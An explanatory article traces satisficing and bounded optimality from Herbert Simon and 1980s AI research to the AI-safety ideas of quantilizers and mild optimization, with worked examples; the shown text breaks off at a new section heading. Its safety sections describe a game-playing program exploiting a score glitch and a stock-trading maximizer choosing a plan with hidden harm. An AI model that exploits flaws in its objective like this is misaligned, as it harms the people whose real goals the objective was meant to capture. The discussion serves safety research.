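# Satisficing and bounded optimality as ancestors of quantilizers and mild optimization

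## What are satisficing, bounded optimality, quantilization and mild optimization?

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to describe how people and organizations choose. Bounded optimality means running the best program that a given machine can run, and the idea comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research of the late 1980s and 1990s. Quantilization and mild optimization date from 2015 and 2016. They came from researchers on the safety of advanced AI, who wanted systems that would deliberately stop short of the best action because their designers might have given them the wrong objective.

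All of these ideas depart from one standard model of choice, the expected utility maximizer.

### Utility and maximization

A utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome: the higher the number, the more the agent prefers the outcome. An action often has several possible outcomes, some likelier than others. To compare such actions, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If action a leads to outcome s with probability P(s | a), and V(s) is the utility of s, the expected utility of the action is

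EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s), summed over all outcomes s.

An expected utility maximizer always picks the action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose a person selling a house is offered $16,000 today. If the seller waits, the next offer is equally likely to be $25,000 or $10,000. If utility is money in thousands of dollars, accepting has a utility of 16 and waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5, so a maximizer waits. But utility need not be proportional to money. A seller who must pay off a $15,000 debt might assign a utility of 0.9 to $16,000, 1 to $25,000 and 0.1 to $10,000. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.55, so the maximizer accepts the $16,000.

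In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices obey a few consistency axioms behaves as if it assigned utilities to outcomes and maximized their expected value. Economists, and later AI researchers, took this as their model of perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent acts on its own beliefs about probabilities, so it need not be omniscient, as Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). But it must do a great deal of calculation, because it has to attach a utility to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and have a probability for each. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity.

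### The four ideas

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option meeting a set threshold. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing”*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, where Simon contrasted it with the economists' view of administrative choice as maximizing. Simon's 1955 article gave the idea a mathematical form. Its simplest version replaces the scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon called the boundary between them the aspiration level and said that it moves with experience. A seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable can take an offer of $16,000 without estimating the chances of getting $25,000.

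That definition doesn't specify what the threshold applies to, and usage differs. Simon's article applies it to outcomes, so the agent searches for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Writers on AI safety usually apply it to expected utility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, describes satisficing in *New paper: “Quantilizers”* as "selecting actions that achieve some minimal threshold of expected utility". A plan can meet one version of the threshold and fail the other. Suppose a plan yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 90, so it meets a threshold of 80 on expected utility, but it fails the same threshold on outcomes because one possible outcome has a utility of 0.

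Satisficing and bounded optimality both belong to bounded rationality, the study of choice by agents with limited information, time and computing power, but bounded optimality keeps the idea of a best choice. Eric Horvitz's 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, listed bounded optimality among the properties he wanted from automated reasoning. On his account, a system has this property if it picks the available reasoning method with the highest expected value, after accounting for the resources the reasoning itself uses. Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to whole programs instead of reasoning methods, and their bounded-optimal agent "behaves as well as possible given its computational resources". They ranked programs rather than single actions because designers control programs, and there may be no program that delivers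 the best action every time. A bounded-optimal agent may sometimes choose a mediocre action, as a satisficer may when an option clears its threshold, but no other program on the same machine would do better overall.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, introduced the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, γ (gamma), a probability distribution over actions that the designers consider fairly safe. It might give each action the probability that a human would perform it. *When to use quantilization*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, justifies trusting human habits on the grounds that people who write an objective may forget some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make.

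A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has passed add up to a fraction q of the probability in the base distribution γ. It then draws one of those actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth of the distribution. With q = 1, it copies γ, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer choosing among the actions that γ allows. MIRI presents quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, though the rule has no fixed utility threshold.

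Mild optimization is a design goal, and a quantilizer is one candidate method for achieving it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask how to build AI systems that pursue their goals without trying too hard. Such a system would spend enough resources to achieve a goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, and then stop. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of painting one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than going on to cover galaxies with pink cars or pursue tiny improvements in its score. The goal is informal, and Taylor and colleagues described the field as wide open, with no satisfactory measure yet of how hard a system is optimizing.

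### The cost of thinking and error in the objective

As originally presented, satisficing and bounded optimality deal with the time and effort that thinking takes, whereas quantilization and mild optimization deal with errors in the objective.

Simon wanted a model of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, too many for any player to work through. Horvitz treated time as the scarce resource. He considered a program in an intensive-care unit that refines its estimate of a patient's condition while the patient struggles to breathe. The estimate keeps improving, but past a certain moment the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of extra precision.

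Both men's arguments hold even when the goal has no fault. The chess player really wants to win, and the physician really wants the patient to recover. Horvitz's system would have no reason to approximate if thinking took no time or resources. He says that its choices converge on those of an ordinary rational agent as the available resources approach the amount required for a complete analysis.

Taylor was concerned about a utility function that leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. The agent's actual objective is its measured utility, U, and the harm that U leaves out is a hidden cost, c. By convention, c is never negative. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later technical post that extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, makes the same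 assumption.

When U is faulty, better thinking can make the result worse. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that learns to play a video game from its score. If it finds a glitch that produces a very high score, it will exploit it and ignore the game that its programmers cared about. A more capable program is better at finding such glitches. They also note that many AI systems of their day were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources and capabilities, so this protection would weaken as systems improved.

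With unlimited computation, a bounded-optimal agent would therefore become a maximizer. A quantilizer would rank its actions more accurately but still draw at random from the top fraction, because more computation would not by itself add the missing harm to U.

### A running example: 100 plans

Suppose an AI system has to choose one of 100 plans for making money on the stock market. The base distribution gives each plan a probability of 1/100. Plan k has measured utility U = k. Plan 100 gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the objective and does hidden harm c = 1,000, while the other 99 plans do no hidden harm. The system can observe U but not c. Each plan produces its result with certainty, so a threshold on outcomes and a threshold on expected utility are equivalent here.

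An agent that drew a plan from the base distribution would have a mean measured utility of 50.5. Its expected harm would be 10, because it would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a harm of 1,000.

The maximizer takes plan 100, which scores 100 and does the full harm of 1,000. The agent is working correctly, since plan 100 is the best plan by its only measure. A bounded-optimal agent would also take plan 100 if its machine could compare a hundred numbers in the time available.

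A satisficer with a threshold of 80 may take any of the 21 plans from 80 to 100, and its rule does not determine which. Simon noted that his procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory action exists nor that there is only one. If the agent examines the plans in order from plan 1 upwards, it stops at plan 80 and does no harm, but if its search happens to produce plan 100 first, it does as much harm as the maximizer. Calculating an expected harm therefore requires an assumption about the search. If each of the 21 plans were equally likely, the mean measured utility would be 90 and the expected harm about 47.6. But the satisficing rule does not include that assumption, and adding it in this example turns the satisficer into a quantilizer with q = 0.21.

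A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from plans 91 to 100, each with probability 1/10. Its mean measured utility is 95.5 and its expected harm is 1,000/10 = 100.

| Agent | Plans it may take | Mean measured utility | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 10 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Satisficer, threshold 80 | 80 to 100 | Between 80 and 100, depending on the search | Between 0 and 1,000, depending on the search |
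| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 91 to 100 | 95.5 | 100 |

The quantilizer scores 4.5 points lower than the maximizer on measured utility and does a tenth of the expected harm. That is still ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, the most that Taylor's guarantee allows for q = 0.1. If one unit of harm cancels one unit of utility, the quantilizer nets −4.5, the maximizer −900, and a plain draw from the base distribution 40.5. In this example, then, a 0.1-quantilizer is far safer than a maximizer but a worse choice than imitating the base distribution.

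### Timeline, 1947–2016

- 1947: Simon publishes *Administrative Behavior*, the book in which Brown locates the first statement of satisficing. The edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's work that Russell and Subramanian cite for expected utility theory dates from the same year.
- 1953: Simon writes a first version of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Its summary announces a model of choice for organisms of limited computational ability.
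- 1955: The finished article appears in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.
- 1957: Simon first uses the term "bounded rationality", in his book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the 1955 article.
- 1971: The statistician I. J. Good distinguishes ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation.
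- 1987: Horvitz uses the term "bounded optimality" for the best choice among methods of reasoning.
- 1988: Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy publish on what Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, calls "anytime algorithms", which can stop at any moment and give a better answer the longer they run.
- 1991: Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald define bounded optimality as a property of an agent's program.
- 1995: Russell and Subramanian construct programs that provably have the property, for a simple class of machines.
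- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, suggests AI agents that satisfice expected reward. Taylor and colleagues connect the suggestion to a paper by Simon from 1956.
- November 2015: MIRI announces Taylor's paper on quantilizers.
- February 2016: The paper appears at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, which the bibliographic index rankdblp dates to 13 February.
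- July 2016: Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch include mild optimization among eight research topics, in the agenda that MIRI announced on 27 July in *New paper: “Alignment for advanced machine learning systems”* (2016).

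## What did Simon mean by satisficing, and what did his critics object?

Simon described satisficing in two papers that he planned as a pair. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts with the limits of the organism that chooses. *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) turns to the organism's surroundings and how simple its rules can be when the surroundings suit them. Economists and philosophers then argued for decades over whether satisficing differs from maximizing and, if it does, whether a rational person could follow it.

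### The procedure of 1955

Simon separated the actions available to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers. Classical rules for choosing among actions include maximizing expected utility and the max-min rule, under which the agent takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Both require the agent to assign a definite pay-off to every outcome. Simon's rule only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and it needs no probabilities because the agent accepts an action only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory.

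The agent saves effort because it doesn't have to examine every action. At the start it may have only a rough idea of where each action leads. It gathers information about the few that seem to lead somewhere satisfactory and stops when it confirms that one does. Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. A player notices a move that might lead to a clearly won position and works through the opponent's replies. If one reply spoils the win, the player drops the move and tries another. When Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, out of roughly 10²⁴ legal ones.

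Simon compared satisficing with linear programming, a mathematical method of planning within fixed limits. A planner can check that a plan stays within the available workforce and steel-making capacity without taking the further step of finding the plan with the highest pay-off. An agent that only wants a pay-off above some minimum can treat that minimum as one more limit, so it only needs to do the check.

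The rule also works for an agent with several goals and no common scale for them. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. A maximizer needs that exchange rate, but Simon's agent sets a minimum for each goal and accepts a job that meets them all. Simon suggested treating a group the same way, with a minimum for each member.

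If several actions are good enough, the agent takes the first one it finds. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without worrying about whether another move also mates. If no action is good enough, the agent can lower its aspiration level, or keep it and look for actions it had not considered. Simon expected the aspiration level to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and to rise when they are easy to find. He called an organism more persistent the more it relied on wider search. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) treats both changing the aspiration level and widening the search as parts of his concept.

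Simon had seen the second adjustment in an informal trial. He gave students and friends a business problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose only among the options he listed, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

### The foraging organism of 1956

In the second paper, Simon imagined an organism whose only goal is to eat. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, a psychology article that reuses the model, describes the organism as living on a plane dotted with heaps of food or in a maze of branching paths. It can store only a limited amount of energy and needs a minimum amount to survive, which is its aspiration level. When its energy is below that level, it explores until it finds food and then eats; otherwise it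 rests.

Whether such a creature survives depends on how common food is where it lives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one point in 1,000 in the maze holds food, that each move brings 100 new points into view, and that the organism can make 60 moves before it starves. It will see 6,000 points, and the chance that none of them holds food is 0.999^6,000, or about 1 in 400, ignoring the moves it needs to reach the food. If it could store twice as much energy, the chance would fall to about 1 in 160,000, so searching more cleverly would barely improve its odds of survival. But if only one point in 100,000 held food, the original organism would fail to find any about 94% of the time.

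So a simple rule can be enough if the environment is generous and the organism's senses and energy store suit it. The organism doesn't need a utility function or a way to compare routes. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice and do not, in general, optimize. The model supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that a creature could get by without optimizing, but only observation can show that real animals do so. Simon pointed to the few situations in which researchers had compared psychologists' theories of learning with economists' theories of rational choice. The learning theories, which assume much simpler mechanisms, had done rather better.

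In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) regards the structure of the environment as one of the most important factors in Simon's theory. He also notes that Simon acknowledged that his account resembled the robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built small wheeled machines with very simple circuits.

### Was Simon describing people or advising them?

Simon meant satisficing both to describe how people decide and to guide how decisions could be made, but his main aim was a theory of how individuals and groups in organizations actually decide. Near the end of the 1955 article, he wrote that definitions like his might have normative as well as descriptive value. His example of the normative use concerned machines, where such definitions might suggest ways of handling choices far beyond the capacity of any existing or prospective computer. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he was still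 complaining about the "weak and backward development of the descriptive theory of decision making", and about the eminent economists, including Milton Friedman, who had placed such theory outside economics.

In his edited collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004), the philosopher Michael Byron reads the early Simon as making both claims. The normative argument is that a standard people cannot meet would make almost everything they do irrational. Defenders of maximizing answer that people can still measure choices against an unreachable ideal, so that a choice is more rational the closer it comes to the best one.

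In 1955 Simon had little evidence for the descriptive claim beyond introspection and what he called "casual empiricism". Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer later studied 628 used-car dealers and found that 97 percent set prices by a form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3 percent if a car had not sold after 24 days. They lowered their aspiration level when a car didn't sell, much as Simon described, but this leaves open whether they would have earned more by another method.

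### Objection 1: satisficing is maximizing with the cost of search included

In 1961 the economist George Stigler published a theory of how buyers look for low prices. Asking one more seller takes time, so a buyer should keep asking only while the expected saving is worth more than the time. Such a buyer will often stop at a good enough price before finding the lowest one in the market, but is still maximizing, because the time spent searching counts against the saving. On this view, Simon's "satisficing" was a new name for maximizing.

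Simon's example of a person selling a house can show how close the two ideas come. Suppose that the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000, $20,000 or $24,000. Offers stay open, and each extra day on the market costs $2,000. A maximizer who counts the cost of search compares that $2,000 with the average improvement that another day would bring. A satisficer with a threshold of $15,000 looks only at the offer. (An offer is a certain sum of money, so it doesn't matter here whether the threshold applies to outcomes or to expected utility.)

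| Best offer so far | Chance that the next is better | Average gain if it is | Expected gain from another day | Expected gain minus $2,000 | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 3/4 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | Waits | Waits |
| $16,000 | 1/2 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | Waits | Sells |
| $20,000 | 1/4 | $4,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | Sells | Sells |
| $24,000 | 0 | none | $0 | −$2,000 | Sells | Sells |

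The two sellers respond differently only to the $16,000 offer. If the satisficer's threshold were $18,000, an observer could not tell them apart by their behavior.

In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) argues that the two stopping rules are different even though they can lead to the same stopping point. A satisficer stops because the best option so far is good enough. The maximizer, whom Schmidtz calls a subtle optimizer, stops because the probability of finding something better, multiplied by the utility of finding it, is less than the cost of looking. In the table, the satisficer needs only the first column, while the maximizer needs the first five. If a day on the market cost $500 instead of $2,000, the two would also stop at different points: the maximizer would turn down $20,000 and hold out for $24,000, while a satisficer with a threshold of $18,000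 would still sell.

Simon had worked out the maximizing version himself six years before Stigler's article. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he derived the best acceptance price for each day of a sale. Each price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and using the best acceptance prices from then on, so one finds the prices by working backwards from the last day. Suppose the four possible offers are the same as before, but waiting costs nothing, a refused offer lapses, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the third day. The third day is worth $18,000 on average, so the seller should refuse anything lower on the second day. That makes the second day worth $20,000 on average, so the seller should refuse anything below that on the first. This plan brings in $21,000 on average, compared with $19,875 for taking the first offer above $15,000.

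The simple rule therefore costs the seller $1,125 but requires no probabilities. Simon noted that to calculate the best price, the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of offers on all later days. A seller without that information will be content with "a more bumbling kind of rationality", asking a high price at first, watching the offers and adjusting the price until an acceptable offer arrives.

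The best reply to Stigler's version of the objection is that people can include the costs of search in a calculation only if they know them, and Simon's central argument was that they generally don't. *Mind, rationality, and cognition* likewise describes Simon's program as one in which people satisfice when they cannot optimize. *Embodied Heuristics* criticizes most neoclassical economists for nevertheless reinterpreting bounded rationality as optimization under constraints.

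Byron describes a more general form of the objection that doesn't depend on search. Suppose someone buys a car because it is good enough. Something must make it good enough, perhaps its reliability, its price and the time saved by not looking further. A critic can include all of these in the buyer's utility function, and the purchase then counts as the best one available. Schmidtz replies that this treats people as performing calculations that they often don't perform and lack the information for. Also, a critic who can adjust the utility function afterward can describe almost any choice as maximizing, so the description is poor evidence of how the buyer decided.

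But Schmidtz grants part of the objection. He distinguishes local optimization, which is making one aspect of life go as well as possible, from global optimization, which is making life as a whole go as well as possible. A person who cares about the whole will satisfice over houses and clothes to have time for other things. On his account, satisficing is a real procedure, different from maximizing, but people have reason to do it only when it serves a larger goal that they do want to pursue as well as possible.

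### Objection 2: choosing how much to think starts a regress

The second objection counts against the maximizer, and Simon's defenders can use it in reply to Stigler. If thinking and searching use up resources, a maximizer has to find the best amount of each. But finding that amount also takes thought and information, so the maximizer must then decide how much to devote to that. The economist Sidney Winter raised this problem for firms that try to gather the most profitable amount of information, and the economist John Conlisk made it a main theme of his 1996 review of research on bounded rationality.

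The three-day house sale shows the difficulty. Suppose the seller doesn't know the chances of the four offers and could learn them from a survey of past sales that costs $1,500. The best plan beats the simple threshold by only $1,125, so the survey is a waste of money. But he can't calculate the $1,125 without the survey. He could pay someone to estimate whether the survey is worth buying, but he would then have to decide whether that estimate was worth its price.

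Schmidtz illustrates this with a shopper choosing toothpaste who doesn't care much about the difference between a satisfactory brand and the best one. The shopper could try to find the exact moment at which further searching stops being worth the trouble, but that would require knowing the probability of finding a better brand, and toothpaste may not be worth that much research. Schmidtz agrees that a rough estimate of the stopping point will do, and argues that a shopper who is content with one has satisficed over stopping points.

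Maximizers have a more technical reply, based on a 1991 result by the economist Barton Lipman. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the sequence of decisions about decisions need not be endless. One can build a model in which further levels of deliberation change nothing and the agent's choice is optimal given everything it is uncertain about, including its own reasoning. The result shows that a theorist can describe maximizing consistently, which answers the suspicion that the view is incoherent, but it does not give the seller or the shopper an easy way to find the optimum.

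Simon's satisficer avoids a regress over how to choose its threshold, because it bases the threshold on past experience and nobody has to show that the threshold is the best one before using it. Simon noted in a footnote that his procedure removes the need to estimate the cost of further information. He allowed that an agent may have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which a higher one adjusts the aspiration level used by a lower one, and asked only that theorists make clear which level they are discussing. The regress ends at any level where the agent follows a rule that it has not tried to optimize.

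Satisficing is therefore the better account of how an agent can decide within the time it has. But the argument doesn't establish which unoptimized rule the agent should use, because a careless rule stops the regress as effectively as a wise one.

### Objection 3: the theory does not fix the threshold or the choice

An example in Byron's introduction shows how much a satisficer's choice depends on which outcomes he counts as satisfactory, though Byron uses it for a different purpose. A man at a racetrack has $10. He can keep it, bet it on Toodle-oo at 4 to 1 with a 20 percent chance of winning, or bet it on Beetlebaum at 24 to 1 with a 4 percent chance. He would be satisfied to win more than $100. He would also be satisfied to lose his $10, because he would have had a chance of winning. Keeping the money, or winning the smaller amount on Toodle-oo, would leave him unsatisfied. Under Simon's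 rule, he should bet on Beetlebaum, since both outcomes of that bet are satisfactory, although he has a 96 percent chance of losing. If he instead counted losing as unsatisfactory and keeping his money as satisfactory, he should not bet under the same rule.

Nothing about the horses has changed between the two cases. (Byron calculates that not betting has the highest expected utility if the excitement is ignored, but he counts a lost stake twice. If it is counted once, all three options leave the man with $10 on average.) An observer who doesn't know how the man sorts the outcomes cannot predict what he will do, and anyone advising him has to defend one way of sorting them.

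In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes an absolute standard of "good enough" from a comparative one. Suppose an agent's situation is worth 30, the absolute threshold is 80, and the agent can raise the situation to 60 at most. The absolute standard requires the agent to reach 60, as a maximizer would, but a comparative standard that requires half of the largest possible improvement is met at 45. If the situation is already worth 85 and could rise to 95 at most, the absolute standard requires nothing more, but the comparative one requires a rise to 90. Each standard is therefore stricter than the other in some circumstances, and the word "satisficing" does not specify which one is meant.

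Simon conceded much of this. He wrote that his procedure would work as well as optimization for practical purposes if one could set the minimum pay-off "reasonably" (his quotation marks). He also admitted that he could not predict which of two mating moves a chess player would choose, because nobody had a theory of the order in which players examine their moves. In a house sale the offers arrive in a definite order, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning, but many choices are more like the chess game, where the order is unknown.

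Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level move. When satisfactory options are easy to find, the level rises until few options meet it, which makes the choice nearly unique. When no option can meet it, the level falls until one does. But Simon called this principle vague and said only that it could be formally defined in a number of ways.

The German economists Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann supplied one such definition in their aspiration adaptation theory. They published a version in 1962, and Selten returned to it in 1998. The agent has several goals and no common scale for them, as in Simon's example of the two jobs. Its aspiration level is a list of targets, one for each goal, and the targets move in fixed steps. If the agent cannot meet all its targets together, it lowers the target for one particular goal, called the retreat variable. If it can meet them, it raises the most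 urgent target it can while keeping the whole list achievable, and repeats this until it can raise no more. A firm that cannot reach its targets for both profit and market share might lower its market share target by one step. If it then had room to spare, it might raise its profit target first.

Selten's theory answers the objection more fully than Simon did, because anyone who knows the firm's targets, priorities and options can predict how its aspiration level will change. But an observer still has to discover the priorities, the size of the steps and the retreat variable, which may differ between firms. An agent that raises its targets whenever it can also behaves somewhat more like a maximizer.

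Schmidtz says that he knows of no precise way to define "good enough", but he does offer some guidance. He says that people who know exactly what they want have reason to stop as soon as they find it, whereas people who know their options well but are unsure of their goal do better to set a time limit and take what they like best. He reports that the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed desirable features before looking for a house and resolved to take the first house with at least 85 percent of them. The first one he saw scored 85 percent, and he bought it. His rule was definite and it worked, but no theory of satisficing explains why the figure should be 85 percent rather than 75 or 95. Objection 3 therefore still applies to the general theory, although particular versions such as Selten's avoid much of it.

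### Objection 4: it is irrational to take the worse of two options in plain view

Simon anticipated an objection of this kind. Prices of $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, but any sensible seller would prefer $25,000, and a two-valued scale seems to ignore this. He replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse the first offer before seeing the second, or that extra money above a certain sum may matter so little to the seller that the two-valued scale is a fair approximation. He assumed that a seller who has more than one offer above the acceptance price at the same time takes the highest.

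Michael Slote, an American moral philosopher, defended the stronger claim that a person may rationally choose an option while judging another to be better. He argued for it in a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit and later in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, a homeowner accepts the first good offer for the house even though waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. In Byron's example, someone has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and, all things considered, prefers the Zinfandel at the moment of choosing. On Slote's view, this person may still rationally open the Shiraz because it is satisfactory.

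In the symposium *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984), Pettit allowed that someone may have good though inconclusive reasons for adopting a policy of satisficing. Without such a reason, he held, the policy is irrational, because whatever makes one option better than another is also a reason to choose it. Schmidtz applies the argument to a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, finds both satisfactory and prefers the larger. The seller cannot justify taking $200,000 as satisfactory, because the other offer is satisfactory too.

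Slote replied that rationality does not always demand a reason for taking one option over another. A woman who grabs a blouse from her closet is not irrational just because she cannot explain why she took that one. Schmidtz agreed, since it makes sense to leave the choice to impulse if she is late for her train. But he argued that declining to compare her blouses is different from comparing them and then deliberately wearing the one she likes less.

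He also distrusts the house sale example. People feel that it is sensible to accept a good offer promptly, but they have learned this in a world where turning one down is risky. Slote asks them to imagine that the risk is gone and still keep the intuition.

Another defense draws on the moral idea of supererogation, which means doing more than duty requires. Most people think that morality obliges them to call for help in an emergency but not to risk their lives for a stranger. Slote suggested that rationality might also require only a minimum and leave anything better optional. Byron thinks this somewhat weakens the objection based on the two bottles, which assumes that we judge choices purely by how well they satisfy preferences. If rationality imposes duties instead, those duties could have a threshold. But he adds that someone would still have to work out the details, and a critic may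 ask why our duties to our own preferences should stop short of what we prefer.

Some of Slote's defenders appeal to the virtue of moderation. A diner who could take three pieces of chocolate cake may decide that one is enough. Schmidtz replies that moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing concerns how a person looks for it. Someone whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty, for example, regards an enormous amount as the least that is satisfactory. And a diner who takes one piece because she values moderation has chosen the option she prefers, so she is not an example of someone choosing a worse option.

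The best case for settling for less comes from situations with no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so fast that he would always do better to wait another day. But if he always waits, he never drinks it. It is rational for him to settle on New Year's Eve, even though the wine would be better a day later. Real choices can also lack a best option when values conflict. A man torn between pacifism and patriotism may find that enlisting is best by one ideal and worst by the other, with no ranking that combines them.

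These cases limit the objection without refuting it. Pettit's argument still holds, despite Slote's examples, when a person can rank the options, sees the best one and can have it without giving anything up. The agent choosing among the 100 plans is in that position if it can see and compare every score without effort. It would then need a reason to choose plan 80 over plan 100, and Simon's 1955 reasons would not apply, because they concerned the effort of finding and comparing options.

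## Why did AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s turn to bounded optimality?

In the 1980s AI researchers had a clear account of what an ideal agent would do, but their computers could not work out the ideal action in time. Satisficing gave programmers little help in building an agent that could work within that limit. Bounded optimality set a more definite target, which was the best program for a given machine.

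Russell and Subramanian describe much of the AI theory of the period as a pursuit of "calculative rationality", the property of eventually returning the choice that would have been right when the system began to think. A calculatively rational chess program picks the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Faster hardware was unlikely to close such gaps. Horvitz, who worked on medical decision systems at Stanford, cited a recent proof that calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in some belief networks, which are diagrams showing which facts bear on the probability of which others. NP-hard means that no known method is fast in every case, and medical problems often require these harder networks. Robots had a similar difficulty. The computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein wrote in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (1994) that deliberation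 itself degrades a robot's performance.

### Deciding how much to think

I. J. Good had already counted deliberation as a cost in his "type II" rationality of 1971. Russell and Subramanian explain the idea with a chess program that has a time limit for each move and many lines of play it could examine. A type II program examines the lines that will lead it to the best move it could find within the limit. They also quote a 1976 paper in which Simon defined the "global optimization problem" as finding the best decision net of computational costs. So Simon was willing to state the goal as maximization, though he had based his own account on rules that don't require anyone to reach it.

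Horvitz applied the idea to a choice among methods of reasoning. In his intensive-care example, the system has several ways of estimating the probability that the patient has a certain condition. A random simulation is slow but eventually becomes the most precise. A simplified medical model, which leaves out less important connections, gives a better estimate early on but improves less later. A stored default rule is available almost at once and never improves. If the patient can wait a while, the simulation has the highest expected value. If the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, the simplified model does, and if blood pressure collapses, the default rule may be best. The best method changes because delay becomes more harmful, even though the medical question stays the same.

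A system of this kind works best with the anytime algorithms that Dean and Boddy named in 1988. *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, a conference tutorial by Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), contrasts them with traditional algorithms, which give no result until they finish. One example is an algorithm that looks for a short route through a set of cities. It starts with any complete route and swaps pairs of links whenever a swap makes the route shorter. A user can stop it at any time and get a usable route, usually a shorter one if it has run longer.

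Dean and Boddy called the curve of expected quality against computing time a performance profile. With a profile and a price for time, a designer can calculate when the algorithm should stop. Suppose that quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.2t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and that each second costs 0.02. The net value is

1 − e^(−0.2t) − 0.02t,

which is highest at about 11.5 seconds, when quality has reached 0.9. If each second cost 0.1 instead, the algorithm should stop after about 3.5 seconds with a quality of only 0.5.

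Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to single steps of thought, in work published between 1989 and 1991. As Greenwald and Zilberstein present their model, the agent always has a current best action, a, and a set of computations it could perform before acting. The value of a computation S is

V(S) = U([S]) − U([a]),

where U([a]) is the expected utility of acting now, and U([S]) is the expected utility of performing the computation first and then acting, with the delay included. The agent performs the most valuable computation if its value is positive, and otherwise acts.

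Suppose a chess program estimates that its best move so far is worth 0.50. Examining a rival move further takes time worth 0.01 and has a 10 percent chance of showing that the rival is worth 0.70. The expected improvement is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is more than the time is worth, so the program examines the rival. If the chance were only 4 percent, the expected improvement would be 0.008, and the program would play its best move so far at once.

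Such estimates are quick to make because the agent makes two simplifying assumptions: that it will act immediately after one more computation, and that each computation can change its evaluation of only one action. Greenwald and Zilberstein call this kind of control myopic. If two computations are worthless separately but would reveal a much better action together, the agent performs neither.

These methods are all forms of metareasoning, which means deciding how much, and about what, to think before acting. They worked in practice, but their theoretical basis was weak. Metareasoning also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. Designers therefore approximated ideal metareasoning, with no reason to think their approximations were the best available. Horvitz conceded in a footnote that someone has to limit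 the effort spent on metareasoning by experience or rule of thumb, because otherwise the analysis goes on forever. Economists had raised the same regress as an objection to maximizers that account for search costs.

### From the best action to the best program

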